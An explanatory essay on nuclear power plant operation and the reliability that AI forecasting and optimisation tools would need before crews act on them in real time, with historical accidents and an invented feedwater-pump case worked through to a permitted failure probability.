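# How reliable AI predictions and optimisations must be before nuclear plants use them in real-time decisions

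## Real-time decisions at a nuclear plant and the AI now offered for them

A nuclear power plant makes electricity from the heat of splitting uranium atoms. For most of the year, automatic controls keep the plant steady with little help from its operators. Occasionally a pump weakens or a valve sticks, and someone has to make a real-time decision, which is a choice about the running plant that is useful only if made before a deadline. The deadline depends on how fast water boils away, pressure builds or fuel heats up, and can range from a few seconds to half an hour.

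Laboratories and software companies are developing AI for these decisions, either to forecast what the plant will do next or to propose an action. A crew that acts on such an output needs to know how often it will be wrong, missing or late, and what will catch the mistake. Hardly any AI in commercial plants does this work yet, and anyone who wants to use it this way still has to justify doing so.

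### How a pressurised water reactor moves heat

The pressurised water reactor is the most common type of power reactor. Pumps push water through the core, where the fuel heats it to a little over 320°C. A pressuriser, a tank with electric heaters and cold-water sprays, keeps this water at roughly 155 times atmospheric pressure so that it stays liquid. The hot water then flows through thousands of thin tubes inside a tall vessel called the steam generator, where it boils a second body of water that surrounds the tubes at lower pressure. The steam drives the turbine, a condenser turns it back into water, and feedwater pumps return the water to the steam generator. The tube walls keep the two bodies of water separate, so the radioactive coolant stays out of the turbine.

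The steam generator removes the reactor's heat, and its water level shows whether feedwater is arriving as fast as steam is leaving. If too little feedwater arrives, the level can drop far enough to uncover the tubes. Less heat then passes through them, and the water in the reactor circuit gets hotter.

A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive fragments of the split atoms keep giving off heat. This decay heat starts at about 6 to 7% of the earlier power, falls to a little over 1% after an hour, and is still near half a percent after a day. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a percent is 15 megawatts, enough to damage the fuel if no water carries it away. The reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, which were of a different type, shut down as designed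 when the earthquake struck, but their fuel melted because the tsunami then knocked out the cooling.

### Controls, crew and protection system

Ordinary controllers make most of the minute-by-minute adjustments. The feedwater controller, for example, compares the steam generator's water level with its target and the flow of water in with the flow of steam out, then moves a valve to reduce any differences. Others adjust the control rods or run the pressuriser's heaters and sprays.

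Licensed operators monitor the plant under a shift supervisor. They change its power, start and stop equipment, and follow written procedures when an alarm sounds. The control loop consists of the sensors, the controllers and the people whose actions directly change the plant's state in real time. A forecast on a screen becomes part of that loop only when a person or controller acts on it.

The protection system is separate, with its own sensors, usually several for each quantity, and a voting rule, so that one broken sensor cannot cause or block a shutdown. When a measured value reaches a set limit, the system acts without waiting for the crew. It drops the control rods into the core (operators call this a trip) and starts emergency cooling, including separate auxiliary feedwater pumps.

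This arrangement is based on defence in depth, the use of successive independent barriers so that no single failure releases radioactive material. Engineers usually count five levels. Good design and maintenance prevent faults; normal controls and the crew correct small deviations; the protection system and emergency cooling deal with accidents that the designers foresaw; further equipment and procedures limit the damage from worse accidents; and emergency planning protects the people outside. The physical barriers are the fuel's metal cladding, the reactor's pressure-tight circuit and the containment building. Much of the protection depends on independence, because two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 occasions fail together once in a million only if nothing links the two failures.

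A plant must also stay within its approved limits and conditions of operation, called technical specifications in the United States. Some set bounds on values such as pressure and temperature, and others cover equipment. For example, if one auxiliary feedwater pump is out of service, the plant may have three days to repair it before it must begin shutting down. An AI tool can therefore rate an action highly even though these limits and conditions forbid it.

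### Predictions and optimisations

A prediction is an AI estimate, based on sensor readings, of the plant's present or future state, such as the cause of an alarm or the steam generator level ten minutes from now. An optimisation is an action the AI proposes to best meet a stated objective, such as how far to reduce power. To choose it, the AI forecasts the result of each of many candidate actions, scores the results against the objective, and selects the permitted action with the highest score.

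Predictions and optimisations need different evidence. A crew can check a ten-minute forecast of the water level by reading the gauge ten minutes later, but it cannot check whether a recommended action was the best one, because it never sees what the alternatives would have done. An optimisation can also be bad even when every forecast in it is right. If the software is scored on electricity sold but not on how far the plant stays from a trip, it will propose running close to the trip point.

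In the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025), energy consultant Yavuz Arik sees the appeal of letting a computer run through every possibility that an engineer would otherwise have to think of and calculate separately. His condition is that people know the data are accurate. This is hard to meet during a fault, because the fault may be in a sensor.

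### How much the machine decides

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 gives five levels for how people and AI divide work. It describes the levels as notional. They help the agency prepare for applications and do not license anything. The last column below adds an example of each.

| Level | Name | Role of the AI | If the feedwater supply is failing |
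|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI not used | None | The crew works from gauges and procedures |
| 1 | Insight | Helps with optimisation, guidance or business processes that would not affect plant safety, security or control | Software finds reports of similar pump faults |
| 2 | Collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control; a person vets them and carries them out | Software proposes a power cut; an operator checks it and makes it |
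| 3 | Operation | Makes decisions and conducts operations that could affect safety, security or control, with human oversight | Software cuts power while the crew watches |
| 4 | Fully autonomous | Operates, controls and adapts without relying on human intervention or oversight | Software handles the fault alone |

According to the plan, higher levels may need closer regulatory scrutiny. The line between levels 1 and 2 depends on consequences, not on the kind of software. A search tool that an engineer uses when nothing is urgent is at level 1. If the crew relies on the same tool's answer while a pump is failing, the use moves towards level 2.

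A nuclear plant's protection system already acts without human approval, so it would be odd to object to AI on that ground alone. The NRC distinguishes automated systems, which follow rules people wrote beforehand, from autonomous ones, in which an algorithm trained on data determines both when to act and what to do. An engineer can read a rule such as "trip below this level" and test it at the boundary. A trained model contains no such rule to read, so the evidence for it has to come largely from how it behaves.

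### What US plants use in late 2026

IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI for their operations during the year, and that most had accepted. But the same article, quoted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), adds that the language models from the two main suppliers it discusses are under human oversight and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". One supplier is Nuclearn, which claims more than 65 US partners and whose co-founder compares the product to a ChatGPT for nuclear work. Its software searches large collections of records to help staff file regulatory paperwork faster or find out how a plant solved a problem before.

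The other is Atomic Canyon, a Californian company that launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, in August 2026 after a six-month pilot. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two parts: one uses regulatory guides and industry standards to answer plain-language questions, and the other searches past operating experience by meaning instead of by keyword. Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, was an early user. The company presents the launch as a move into "everyday operational use", which evidently refers to the organisation's work and not to controlling plant equipment.

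Diablo Canyon, PG&E's nuclear plant in California, has regularly used Atomic Canyon's related product, Neutron, since August 2025. In The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025), PG&E's Maureen Zawalick called it a copilot, not a decision-maker, and said staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching records. Richard McWhorter, a consultant to the plant's independent safety committee, watched a demonstration in December 2025. According to KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon’s future to an independent safety committee* (2026), he was told that people still make the decisions and check what the tool finds. He saw no significant safety concern, but advised the committee to review the plans often because the technology could come to affect safety.

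That advice looks sensible given where the products are heading. Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting assistant, with a pilot due before the end of 2026. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a presentation by the research institute EPRI to an NRC symposium, lists decision support among the pilot's aims. The slides carry a warning that every screenshot shows unverified output. Troubleshooting still differs considerably from making a ten-minute decision in the control room, but it is closer to that than filing paperwork is.

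A few AI tools work on plant data. *Nuclear's comeback needs a two-way power exchange with AI*, a blog post by the consultancy Verdantix, reports that Constellation and Blue Wave AI Labs have used AI to spot drifting sensors at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania. The post cites avoided power reductions and projected savings, but savings are a poor guide to reliability because they don't show how many bad sensors the software missed. Argonne National Laboratory's PRO-AID is closer to real-time decision-making. It monitors a plant continuously, diagnoses faults by automated reasoning and explains them to staff through a language model. As of April 2025, no commercial nuclear plant had installed it, according to Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?* Researchers have also tried AI on small research reactors, including Purdue University's.

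### Whether machines should make operating decisions

Trey Lauderdale, who founded Atomic Canyon and has a commercial interest in promoting AI, is among the firmest opponents of giving it control. In 2025 he told CalMatters, in an article that The Markup carried, that there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant "right now". By October 2026 he had extended his objection to the long term. IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese account of the IEEE Spectrum article, reports him as saying that AI will not make decisions about plant operation in the short or the long term, because of regulation and risk, and that people will stay involved for a very long time.

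By contrast, *Atoms for Algorithms*, an article from the news site 404 Media, reports that Rian Bahran, a senior nuclear official in the Trump administration, showed a slide that put human intervention in future AI-controlled plants below 5% "during normal operations". The article also quotes a critic who found the claims dangerous. Normal operation consists mostly of hours in which nobody has to make a difficult decision, so a plant could stay below 5% and still depend on its crew in the few minutes when someone does.

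The most ambitious published proposal is "AI for ADANES", a road map that the Institute of Modern Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. ADANES, short for Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System, is the reactor system. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) wrongly describes it as the AI. In ADANES, a particle accelerator fires a beam at a target, which releases neutrons that keep fission going in a core that could not sustain a chain reaction by itself. When the beam is turned off, the chain reaction dies away, though decay heat remains. The design replaces one set of problems with another, because the accelerator, target and core all affect each other and have to run stably together for long periods.

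The road map would build AI into such a plant from design through commissioning to operation and maintenance. *我国首创人工智能赋能核能技术路线全球首发* (孙 and 郑, 2026), a China News Service report, lists its five layers: a single source of data, world models with physics built in, controllability of the physical world, coordination of AI agents, and continuous learning. English reports call the third layer "physical-system control", a stronger phrase than the Chinese, so it is unclear how much direct control the institute intends. If a model keeps learning after it is tested, as the fifth layer implies, the plant will be using a different model from the one tested.

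According to 孙 and 郑, combining data, physical models and expert experience has resolved the conflict between uncontrollable "black box" AI and an industry that tolerates no safety errors. Their report offers no error rate or trial in support. Such evidence would be hard to get from the intended plant, because CiADS, the planned engineering test platform, is still under construction, as Zhang (2026) reported in *China unveils AI road map to advance intelligent nuclear energy systems*. The institute plans industrial use only after verification of the principle, engineering tests and a demonstration plant. ADANES is good evidence of what some reactor designers want, but it provides almost no evidence on whether AI can safely steer a pressurised water reactor that is running today.

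### A feedwater pump that slowly loses flow

A smaller case, at level 2 on the NRC's scale, illustrates the reliability question. The case and all its figures are invented.

A pressurised water reactor is running at full power when one of its feedwater pumps begins to lose flow. At first the feedwater controller hides the trouble by opening its valve wider. Then the valve has no travel left, the steam generator level starts to fall, and an alarm sounds. From that moment the crew has 10 minutes in which a cut in power can still prevent a trip. The protection system will trip the reactor if the level reaches 20%. (The percentage refers to the range of the level instrument and not to the amount of water in the vessel.)

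An AI tool reads the flows, level, pressure and power. It proposes how much to cut power, which is an optimisation, and forecasts that the level will then fall to 27% before recovering, which is a prediction. The measured level dips at first because the turbine takes less steam when the plant cuts power, which raises the pressure in the steam generator and shrinks the steam bubbles in the boiling water. If the cut is too small, the weakened pump can't keep up, but a cut that is too large and sudden can drive the level down to 20% by itself. The crew wants a cut between the two and has little time to work it out by hand.

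The crew can accept the proposal or reject it and use the fallback, the safe action that the plant has defined in advance for an AI output that is missing, late or not good enough. The forecast of 27% leaves a margin of 7 percentage points above the trip. To judge whether that margin is enough, the crew also needs to know how far off forecasts of this kind usually are, which the 27% figure does not show.

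A demand is any occasion when the crew needs the AI's output. If each reactor has one demand a year, a tool that fails on one demand in 100 would fail about once a century at a single reactor, but about once a year across a fleet of 94.

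## How a wrong or late AI output can lead to an accident

Most failures of such a tool would only reduce a plant's electricity output. For the fuel to be damaged, the core has to go without enough cooling until the water around the fuel boils away. The uncovered fuel then overheats, its metal cladding reacts with steam and releases hydrogen, and eventually the fuel melts. An AI output can lead to this only if it changes what a controller or a person does and several barriers then fail as well.

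A bad AI output can lead to damaged fuel in five main ways. No nuclear accident is known to have involved AI in any of these ways, so the evidence comes from events in which ordinary gauges, software and people failed similarly. Three of the four reactors in these events were boiling-water reactors, in which water boils around the fuel inside the reactor vessel and the steam goes straight to the turbine. Feedwater therefore directly replaces the water that covers the core.

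### A wrong command in the control loop

Suppose the software in the invented feedwater case could cut power itself while the crew watched, which is level 3 on the NRC's scale. It misdiagnoses the fault and cuts power too sharply. The steam generator level drops to 20%, and the protection system trips the reactor. So far the plant has only lost output. But the core still produces decay heat, and the weakened feedwater supply may stop, so the auxiliary feedwater pumps have to start. If they don't, the steam generators boil dry. The reactor's water then heats up, and the rising pressure forces some out through relief valves on the pressuriser. The crew can still pump cold water into the reactor and let the hot water out through those valves. If this fails too, the core slowly loses its water.

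A wrong command can damage fuel in this way only if the crew fails to correct it and both the auxiliary feedwater and the emergency injection then fail. Even then, the containment building would stand between the damaged fuel and the people outside.

The start of such a sequence occurred at Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama on 19 August 2006, when both of the recirculation pumps that drive water through the core stopped because their speed controllers no longer responded. The NRC (2007) reported that the plant attributed the failure to excessive traffic on the network that linked its control equipment. Every device on such a network has to spend time reading each broadcast message, including those meant for other devices, and too many messages can lock it up. A controller for the equipment that purifies the plant's water failed at the same moment. The plant's engineers could not establish whether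 that controller had caused the excess traffic or had been disabled by it.

Without the pumps, too little water was flowing through the reactor for the power it was producing. In that state, boiling and power can start to drive each other up and down. Plant procedures required an immediate manual shutdown, and the crew carried it out. In July, the NRC (2007) told Congress that the reactor had been shut down from 40% power and that every safety system had worked as designed. It also acknowledged that nobody had conclusively found the source of the traffic. The controllers had stopped responding, which was as bad for the pumps as a wrong action would have been. AI software on the same kind of network could lock up in this way, or produce traffic that locks up other equipment.

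On 7 March 2008, the Hatch 2 plant in Georgia lost its feedwater and needed its emergency pumps. The reactor shut down automatically and stayed off for 48 hours. An engineer had installed an update on a business computer that collected data from one of the plant's control systems. Restarting the computer also reset data on the control system, according to *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008). The engineer did not know that the software synchronised the two machines.

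The NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) gives the official sequence. At 14:46 the reactor, then at full power, shut down because its water level was low after it lost feedwater. The level kept falling to about 60 inches below the instrument's zero mark. The top of the fuel was about 150 inches below zero, so some 90 inches (2.3 metres) of water still covered it. Two back-up pumps, which had started automatically when the level reached 35 inches below zero, restored the level. The flow from one of them oscillated until the crew took manual control of it.

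Krebs wrote that the safety systems mistook missing data for a drop in water, but the NRC recorded a real drop. The accounts can be reconciled if the reset made the control system cut off the feedwater, because the protection system would then have been responding correctly to a real loss. The difference matters because in Krebs's version the shutdown was needless and the reactor had plenty of water, whereas in the NRC's version a software update created a situation in which the back-up pumps had to work.

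### A wrong diagnosis that leads the crew to stop a needed system

The accident at Three Mile Island 2, a pressurised water reactor in Pennsylvania, also began with a loss of feedwater, at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979. Pressure in the reactor circuit rose, a relief valve on the pressuriser opened, and the reactor tripped, all within about eight seconds. The valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open. A light in the control room went out, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had shut, but the light showed only the electrical command to the valve, not its position.

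Water poured out through the valve. After about two minutes the pressure had fallen far enough for the protection system to start emergency injection. But the crew was watching the water level in the pressuriser, which was rising because the circuit was losing water and beginning to boil, and the steam was pushing water up into the pressuriser. The operators' training had stressed never letting it fill completely. They concluded that the reactor had too much water, and less than five minutes into the accident they stopped one injection pump and cut back the flow from another. Nobody closed a second valve, which could have isolated the leak, until two hours and 22 minutes after the start. About half the core melted. The containment held back most of the radioactive material, and the NRC estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received an average dose of about 0.01 millisieverts,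 a small fraction of a year's natural background.

A diagnostic AI connected to the same instruments would have received the same misleading information. If it had learned that the light meant a closed valve, its diagnosis would probably have matched the crew's. Because people tend to accept a machine's answer, this would have made the mistake harder to abandon. In the feedwater case, a similar error would occur if software attributed the falling level to a faulty gauge, and the crew then stopped the auxiliary feedwater for fear of overfilling the steam generator.

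Several barriers have to fail before a wrong AI diagnosis can damage fuel. Others on the crew would have to miss the readings that contradict it, and the crew would have to depart from its emergency procedures. After Three Mile Island, US plants rewrote those procedures around symptoms, such as how far the reactor's water is below its boiling point. An operator who follows them can keep the core cool without knowing what has broken. These procedures are probably the best protection against a wrong AI diagnosis, provided that the crew does not skip a step because of it.

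The form of the output matters as well as its accuracy. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) asks whether a language model in the control room should explore possible causes of a failure or present a final diagnosis. A crew can check a list of possible causes, but may stop checking if it is given a single confident answer. At Three Mile Island, the crew stopped checking too early even without such software.

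The protection system offers little defence here because its designers let operators take over the emergency pumps. They had good reason to allow this. At Hatch, for example, manual control steadied the oscillating pump.

### A warning that comes late or not at all

If the AI in the feedwater case fails to warn that the pump is weakening, or delivers its forecast twelve minutes after the alarm when the crew had only ten minutes to act, the crew loses its chance to avoid a trip. The protection system does not need the forecast, so it still trips the reactor at 20% and starts the auxiliary feedwater. The missing or late warning can lead to something worse than a trip only if the ordinary alarms and the crew's own monitoring do not make up for it and the emergency cooling then fails too.

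A late warning is more dangerous when only people can deal with the problem. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and no automatic system closed the second valve behind it, so the crew had to realise that it needed closing. One clue was that the pipe beyond the stuck valve was hot, but the operators already knew of a small leak there and blamed it for the heat. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident. The presidential commission on the accident found that the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones, and that the printer logging the alarms at one point ran more than two and a half hours behind.

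AI might well have helped with that flood of alarms. Bye suggests that software, perhaps even a language model, could filter alarms during a disturbance, but he also points out that operators often recognise the state of the plant from the pattern of alarms, which a filter changes. If the filter hides 99 irrelevant alarms and the one that matters, the crew may be worse off than with no filter, because a quiet screen looks reassuring. Bye intends the software to add to the operators' own analysis of the alarms. This is much safer than replacing their analysis, since operators can still notice an alarm that the filter wrongly ranks low.

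Computers can also fail just when people need them. Krebs describes a fuel pipeline that ruptured near Bellingham, Washington, in June 1999, killing three young people. Investigators found that a computer failure just before the rupture had locked out the control room, so technicians could not relieve the pressure. Reactors have protection that pipelines lack, but the case shows the danger of any plan that lets the crew act only through software.

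### Optimisation that uses up safety margin

An optimisation can make a plant less safe even when no single output looks wrong. In the invented feedwater case, software scored mainly on electricity sales might propose a smaller power cut, which would let the level fall to 22% instead of 27%. The margin above the trip point would shrink from 7 percentage points to 2, so a forecasting error of 3 points, previously harmless, would trip the reactor.

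The same thing can happen slowly. Over several months, software might propose slightly higher power, slightly later pump maintenance and a slightly lower water level, all of them permitted. Each change leaves the crew a little less time to respond when something breaks. The plant then trips more often, and each trip depends on equipment that might not work.

A worse possibility is that the trip comes at its usual limit but too late. Engineers choose trip limits by calculating how accidents would develop from an assumed range of starting conditions. If an optimiser moves the plant outside that range, for example by letting one part of the core run hotter than the analysis allowed, the fuel could overheat before the protection system has shut the reactor down. The limits and conditions of operation exist largely to prevent this. An optimisation could damage fuel only if either those limits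 omitted the relevant combination of conditions or the software could breach them, engineers reviewing its proposals missed the problem, and an accident then began while the plant was outside the analysed range.

None of the four historical events began this way, so there is less evidence for this route than for the others. Browns Ferry is a partial parallel. Operators generally may not deliberately run a boiling-water reactor at high power with low flow, even when the power and the flow would each be acceptable under other conditions. An optimiser given separate limits for power and flow, but not the rule against this combination, could propose it.

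### One bad input that misleads the AI, the crew and the protection system together

Nuclear plants commonly measure the water level in steam generators and boiling-water reactors by comparing the weight of the water in the vessel with the weight of a separate column of water, called the reference leg. The reference leg should always be full, so a smaller difference means a higher level in the vessel. But if the water in the reference leg boils away, the difference also shrinks, and the gauge reads too high.

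If this happened in the feedwater case, the real level might be 15% while the gauges showed 35%. The AI would forecast a comfortable recovery, and the crew would check the gauge and agree. The protection system might not trip the reactor on low level either, because its own gauges work on the same principle and have been exposed to the same heat. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single fault disables several supposedly independent barriers. A voting rule can't correct the error when all the gauges are wrong in the same direction. For fuel damage to follow, the plant's other measurements must also fail to trip the reactor in time, and the crew must overlook signs such as more steam leaving than feedwater arriving.

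Fukushima Daiichi 1 had a gauge failure of this kind. The earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, and about 50 minutes later the tsunami cut off nearly all electrical power, including the batteries that ran the instruments. At 21:19 workers used temporary batteries to read the gauge, which showed water 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel. By 22:00 it showed 55 centimetres. According to a later analysis by TEPCO, the plant's owner, the water had dropped below the top of the fuel about three hours after the earthquake, and damage had begun about an hour after that. Heat had probably boiled off the water in the gauge's reference leg. When workers recalibrated the gauge in May, they found the water level was more than five metres below the original top of the fuel.

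The meltdown was under way before anyone saw the false reading, so the reading did not start it. But the reading supported the belief at the plant's emergency centre that the isolation condenser, a cooling system that needs no pumps, was still working. Rising radiation and then, shortly before midnight, a containment pressure above the design limit showed that the condenser was not working. The reactor building exploded the following afternoon. Two other reactors at the site also melted down, and the accident as a whole forced more than 100,000 people to leave their homes.

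Unit 1's protection system had already shut the reactor down and then lost power, so the false level reading did not affect it. The event is therefore strong evidence that a faulty gauge can mislead the people in charge, but weaker evidence that the same fault could also disable the protection system. That second claim is based on how the gauges work.

AI could help here if it compared the water level with independent measurements, such as flows and temperatures, and warned the crew when the measurements didn't match. A model that relies mainly on the level gauge would only give the crew a third source with the same error.

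### When a protection system makes AI errors harmless

People often argue that an AI error can at worst shut the plant down for a few days, because the protection system is independent of the AI. Bye argues more carefully that if an AI controller has limited inputs and outputs, engineers can test it for its intended use, and conventional safety systems can deal with the consequences if it fails. The safety claim then rests on those systems, so using the AI can be safe even if the AI itself is not. US rules support this argument by requiring that credible failures in other equipment not stop a safety system from doing its job.

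The argument is strong for wrong commands. Faults in ordinary control equipment at Browns Ferry and Hatch both ended in safe shutdowns. The argument holds when the plant starts within its approved limits, the error produces a condition that the protection system can measure, the emergency equipment works, and nobody switches it off. In the other routes to an accident, at least one of these conditions is not met.

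| Route | What the protection system does | When fuel damage is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong command | Trips the reactor and starts emergency cooling | The emergency cooling fails |
| Wrong diagnosis | Starts the system that the plant needs | The crew stops that system |
| Late or missing warning | Acts without the warning if the plant reaches a trip limit | Only people can deal with the fault, and they act too late |
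| Lost safety margin | Trips the reactor at the usual limit | The plant started too close to damage for the trip to be in time |
| Bad shared input | May do nothing, if its own gauges are wrong too | No other measurement causes a trip in time, and the crew believes the gauges |

The barriers that should stop a wrong command from causing an accident are not always all working. In 1988 Hatch 2 lost its feedwater while running at 98% power, after air got into the pipes as operators prepared a pump for service. According to an NRC analysis, the reactor shut down and its two back-up pumps received signals to start, but one did not come up to speed because a switch on a valve had failed. The plant's *Licensee Event Report* (1988) lists the switch's replacement among the repairs. Twenty years later, the NRC's *Hatch 2 3Q/2008 Plant Inspection Findings* (2008) reported that water left in the oil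 system had corroded the controls of the high-pressure injection pump, which was out of service for an unplanned repair. The NRC rated the safety significance as very low and did not connect the problem with the March shutdown. But if an AI error had occurred during that repair, the plant would have had one fewer pump available to respond.

A needless shutdown carries some risk as well as a cost, because it gives the plant's safety systems another chance to fail. In its notice on Browns Ferry, the NRC said that the event had "unnecessarily challenged" those systems. How much risk an AI tool adds in this way depends on how often it causes extra shutdowns, which is a question for the accident-frequency calculation.

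The other weak point is the assumption that engineers know everything the AI can affect. The computer at Hatch belonged to the business network, and nobody had installed it to control feedwater. Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology, knew that the two networks could communicate in both directions but had not yet corrected this. Bye warns that AI could create similar hidden links. A search tool used by engineers could later supply advice to the control room, and a mistake in AI-assisted maintenance could leave a pump unable to start months afterwards. The protection system would then be relying on a pump that the AI had helped to disable. Rules for separating the AI from safety equipment can reduce these risks, but they cannot stop a crew from believing a wrong diagnosis.

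### Whether AI has already caused a nuclear event

As of October 2026, no regulator or plant owner is known to have attributed a nuclear event to AI. This finding does not come from a systematic search of official event records, and even such a search could miss a case. The NRC's first notice about Hatch, filed two and a half hours after the shutdown, described the lost feedwater but not the software update, because the cause was still under investigation. A brief report about a pump or a valve could also omit an AI error.

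An accident-free record would also be weak evidence of reliability at this stage. *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (International Atomic Energy Agency, September 2025) describes several decades of research on AI for jobs such as fault diagnosis, but still treats moving from research to working plants as a problem to solve. Hardly any crew has had to act on an AI output during a real fault, so there have been very few chances for a wrong or late output to cause an accident.

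## Setting how reliable the AI must be for a given decision

A plant has to decide in advance how often an AI tool may fail, because there are too few real demands on record to show whether the tool is good enough. The usual measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the output is missing, late or wrong enough to matter when the crew needs it.

The required reliability depends on the use. One failure in 100 demands may be acceptable if several sound barriers back up the AI, but far too many if a single fault could disable both the AI and those barriers. Engineers therefore first identify the decision and the errors that could cause harm, then classify the function by its importance to safety, set a limit on how often those errors may lead to an accident, and use that limit to calculate the AI's allowable failure probability.

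### Naming the decision and its harmful errors

"Helping with feedwater faults" is too vague to have a reliability target. A usable description of the task in the invented case would be "when one feedwater pump loses flow with the reactor at full power, propose, within 10 minutes of the alarm, a power reduction that keeps the steam generator level above 20%". This gives the starting conditions, the deadline and the test of success.

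A power cut that is too small or too large can bring the level down to the trip point. The harm from forecasting errors is less symmetrical. If a forecast of 27% is 8 percentage points too high, the level actually falls to 19% and the reactor trips. A forecast that is 8 points too low leads the crew to reject a sound proposal and use the fallback, which mostly reduces electricity output. The plant can therefore allow more forecasts that are too low than too high.

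Developers can sometimes make a system err more often on the safer side. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives the example of a face-recognition lock that its makers bias towards refusing entry. The feedwater tool has no such simple setting, because a cut that is far too cautious causes the trip that the crew wants to avoid.

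Adelard also warns that many AI tasks lack a clear definition of failure. Nobody can be certain which power reduction would have been best, but the plant can count a proposal as a failure if following it would take the level to 20%. Engineers can test proposals against that definition in a simulator.

### Classifying the function

Nuclear engineers classify a function by how much safety depends on it. The international standard IEC 61226 has three categories. Category A functions, such as tripping the reactor and starting the auxiliary feedwater, play the main role in keeping a foreseen accident from having unacceptable consequences. Category B functions support or complement category A functions, and category C functions play an indirect role in safety. Functions that do not matter to safety have no category. The United States mainly distinguishes equipment that is "safety-related" from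 equipment that is not.

The feedwater tool would probably be in category C, because the protection system can trip and cool the reactor without it. The same software would have a much more important function if the plant's emergency procedures required operators to rely on its diagnosis when deciding whether to stop an injection pump, even if it were called "advisory". At Three Mile Island, the operators who stopped the injection were relying on a light and a gauge that only displayed information.

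The category determines how strictly the plant must design, test and document the system. In the UK it also indicates what reliability to expect. ONR's guidance for its inspectors associates the lowest class of safety system with failure on between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands, the middle class with 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the highest with 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Engineers can use these ranges to check the calculation that follows. If they have put a tool in the lowest class but need it to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, either the classification or the calculation is wrong.

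### Setting a ceiling on accidents

The ceiling is the highest accident frequency the plant will accept from this one use of AI, and it has to be a small part of the plant's total risk. US regulators have long used one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark for the whole plant. NRC guidance on plant changes treats an increase of less than one such accident in a million reactor-years as very small.

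The invented plant sets its ceiling at 1 in 10 million a year, a tenth of the "very small" increase. The ceiling is this strict, even for a tool that only advises, because a plant that buys one AI tool is likely to buy others, and ten tools with this ceiling would together use up that whole increase.

### Working back to the AI's permitted failure probability

The frequency of accidents that follow from a failure of the AI is:

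**f × p × q × r**

Here f is the number of demands a year, p is the AI's probability of failure on demand, q is the probability that the crew does not correct that failure, and r is the probability that the protection system, including the pumps it starts, then fails to shut down and cool the reactor.

Suppose that f is 1, q is 0.1 and r is 0.0001. For the product to stay at or below 1 in 10 million (0.0000001), p can be at most:

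0.0000001 ÷ (1 × 0.1 × 0.0001) = 0.01

The AI may therefore fail on one demand in 100, or once a century. The crew misses one failure in ten, so an uncorrected failure reaches the protection system once in 1,000 years. The protection system fails in one of 10,000 such cases, which gives one accident in 10 million years. This calculation is cautious in one respect, because it treats every such protection system failure as an accident even though the crew might still cool the core through the pressuriser's relief valves.

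The calculation is less cautious about whether the failures are independent. For q, it must use the chance that the crew misses this tool's errors under time pressure, which may be much higher than the crew's ordinary error rate. Similarly, r must be the chance that the protection system fails in the circumstances that misled the AI. If a fault in the level gauges caused the AI's error and also affects the protection system, r might rise from 0.0001 to 0.01. The AI's permitted failure probability would then fall to 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 demands.

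| Invented case | f | q | r | Highest permitted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Ten demands a year | 10 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Crew accepts every output | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Sensor error also weakens the protection system | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Same sensor error, and the crew believes the gauges | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

The fourth row assumes that every AI failure comes from the shared sensor fault, but in practice only some would. Even if only 1% of the AI's failures share a cause with a protection system failure, the average value of r roughly doubles and the permitted p falls to about 0.005. If 10% do, the permitted p is about 0.0009, less than a tenth of the original figure. An engineer who wants to relax the AI's target would often do better to give the protection system a measurement that works on a different principle.

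A tool can also be allowed to fail more often if its failures are obvious. The crew can hardly overlook a blank screen, but it may well accept a plausible wrong number. Suppose the crew mishandles only 2% of missing outputs, compared with 10% of wrong ones. The tool could then give a wrong output on 0.8% of demands and no output on another 1% without exceeding the ceiling. That is a total failure rate of 1.8%, compared with the 1% allowed if every failure were a wrong output. Software that withholds doubtful outputs can therefore be safer than software that always gives one, provided the crew has a fallback ready.

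### Counting errors when nothing is wrong

Probability of failure on demand, p, does not count errors made when there is no demand. For example, a tool that monitors the plant all year can propose a drastic power cut when every pump is healthy. If the crew acts on that proposal, the reactor may trip.

Suppose the tool does this once every two years, the crew acts on one such proposal in ten, and each one they act on causes a trip. That adds one trip every 20 years. With the same protection system, the accident frequency from these extra trips is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.0001, or 5 in a million per year, which is 50 times the ceiling. To stay within the ceiling, the tool could make such a proposal only once a century, and even that would use up the whole allowance, leaving none for errors during real faults.

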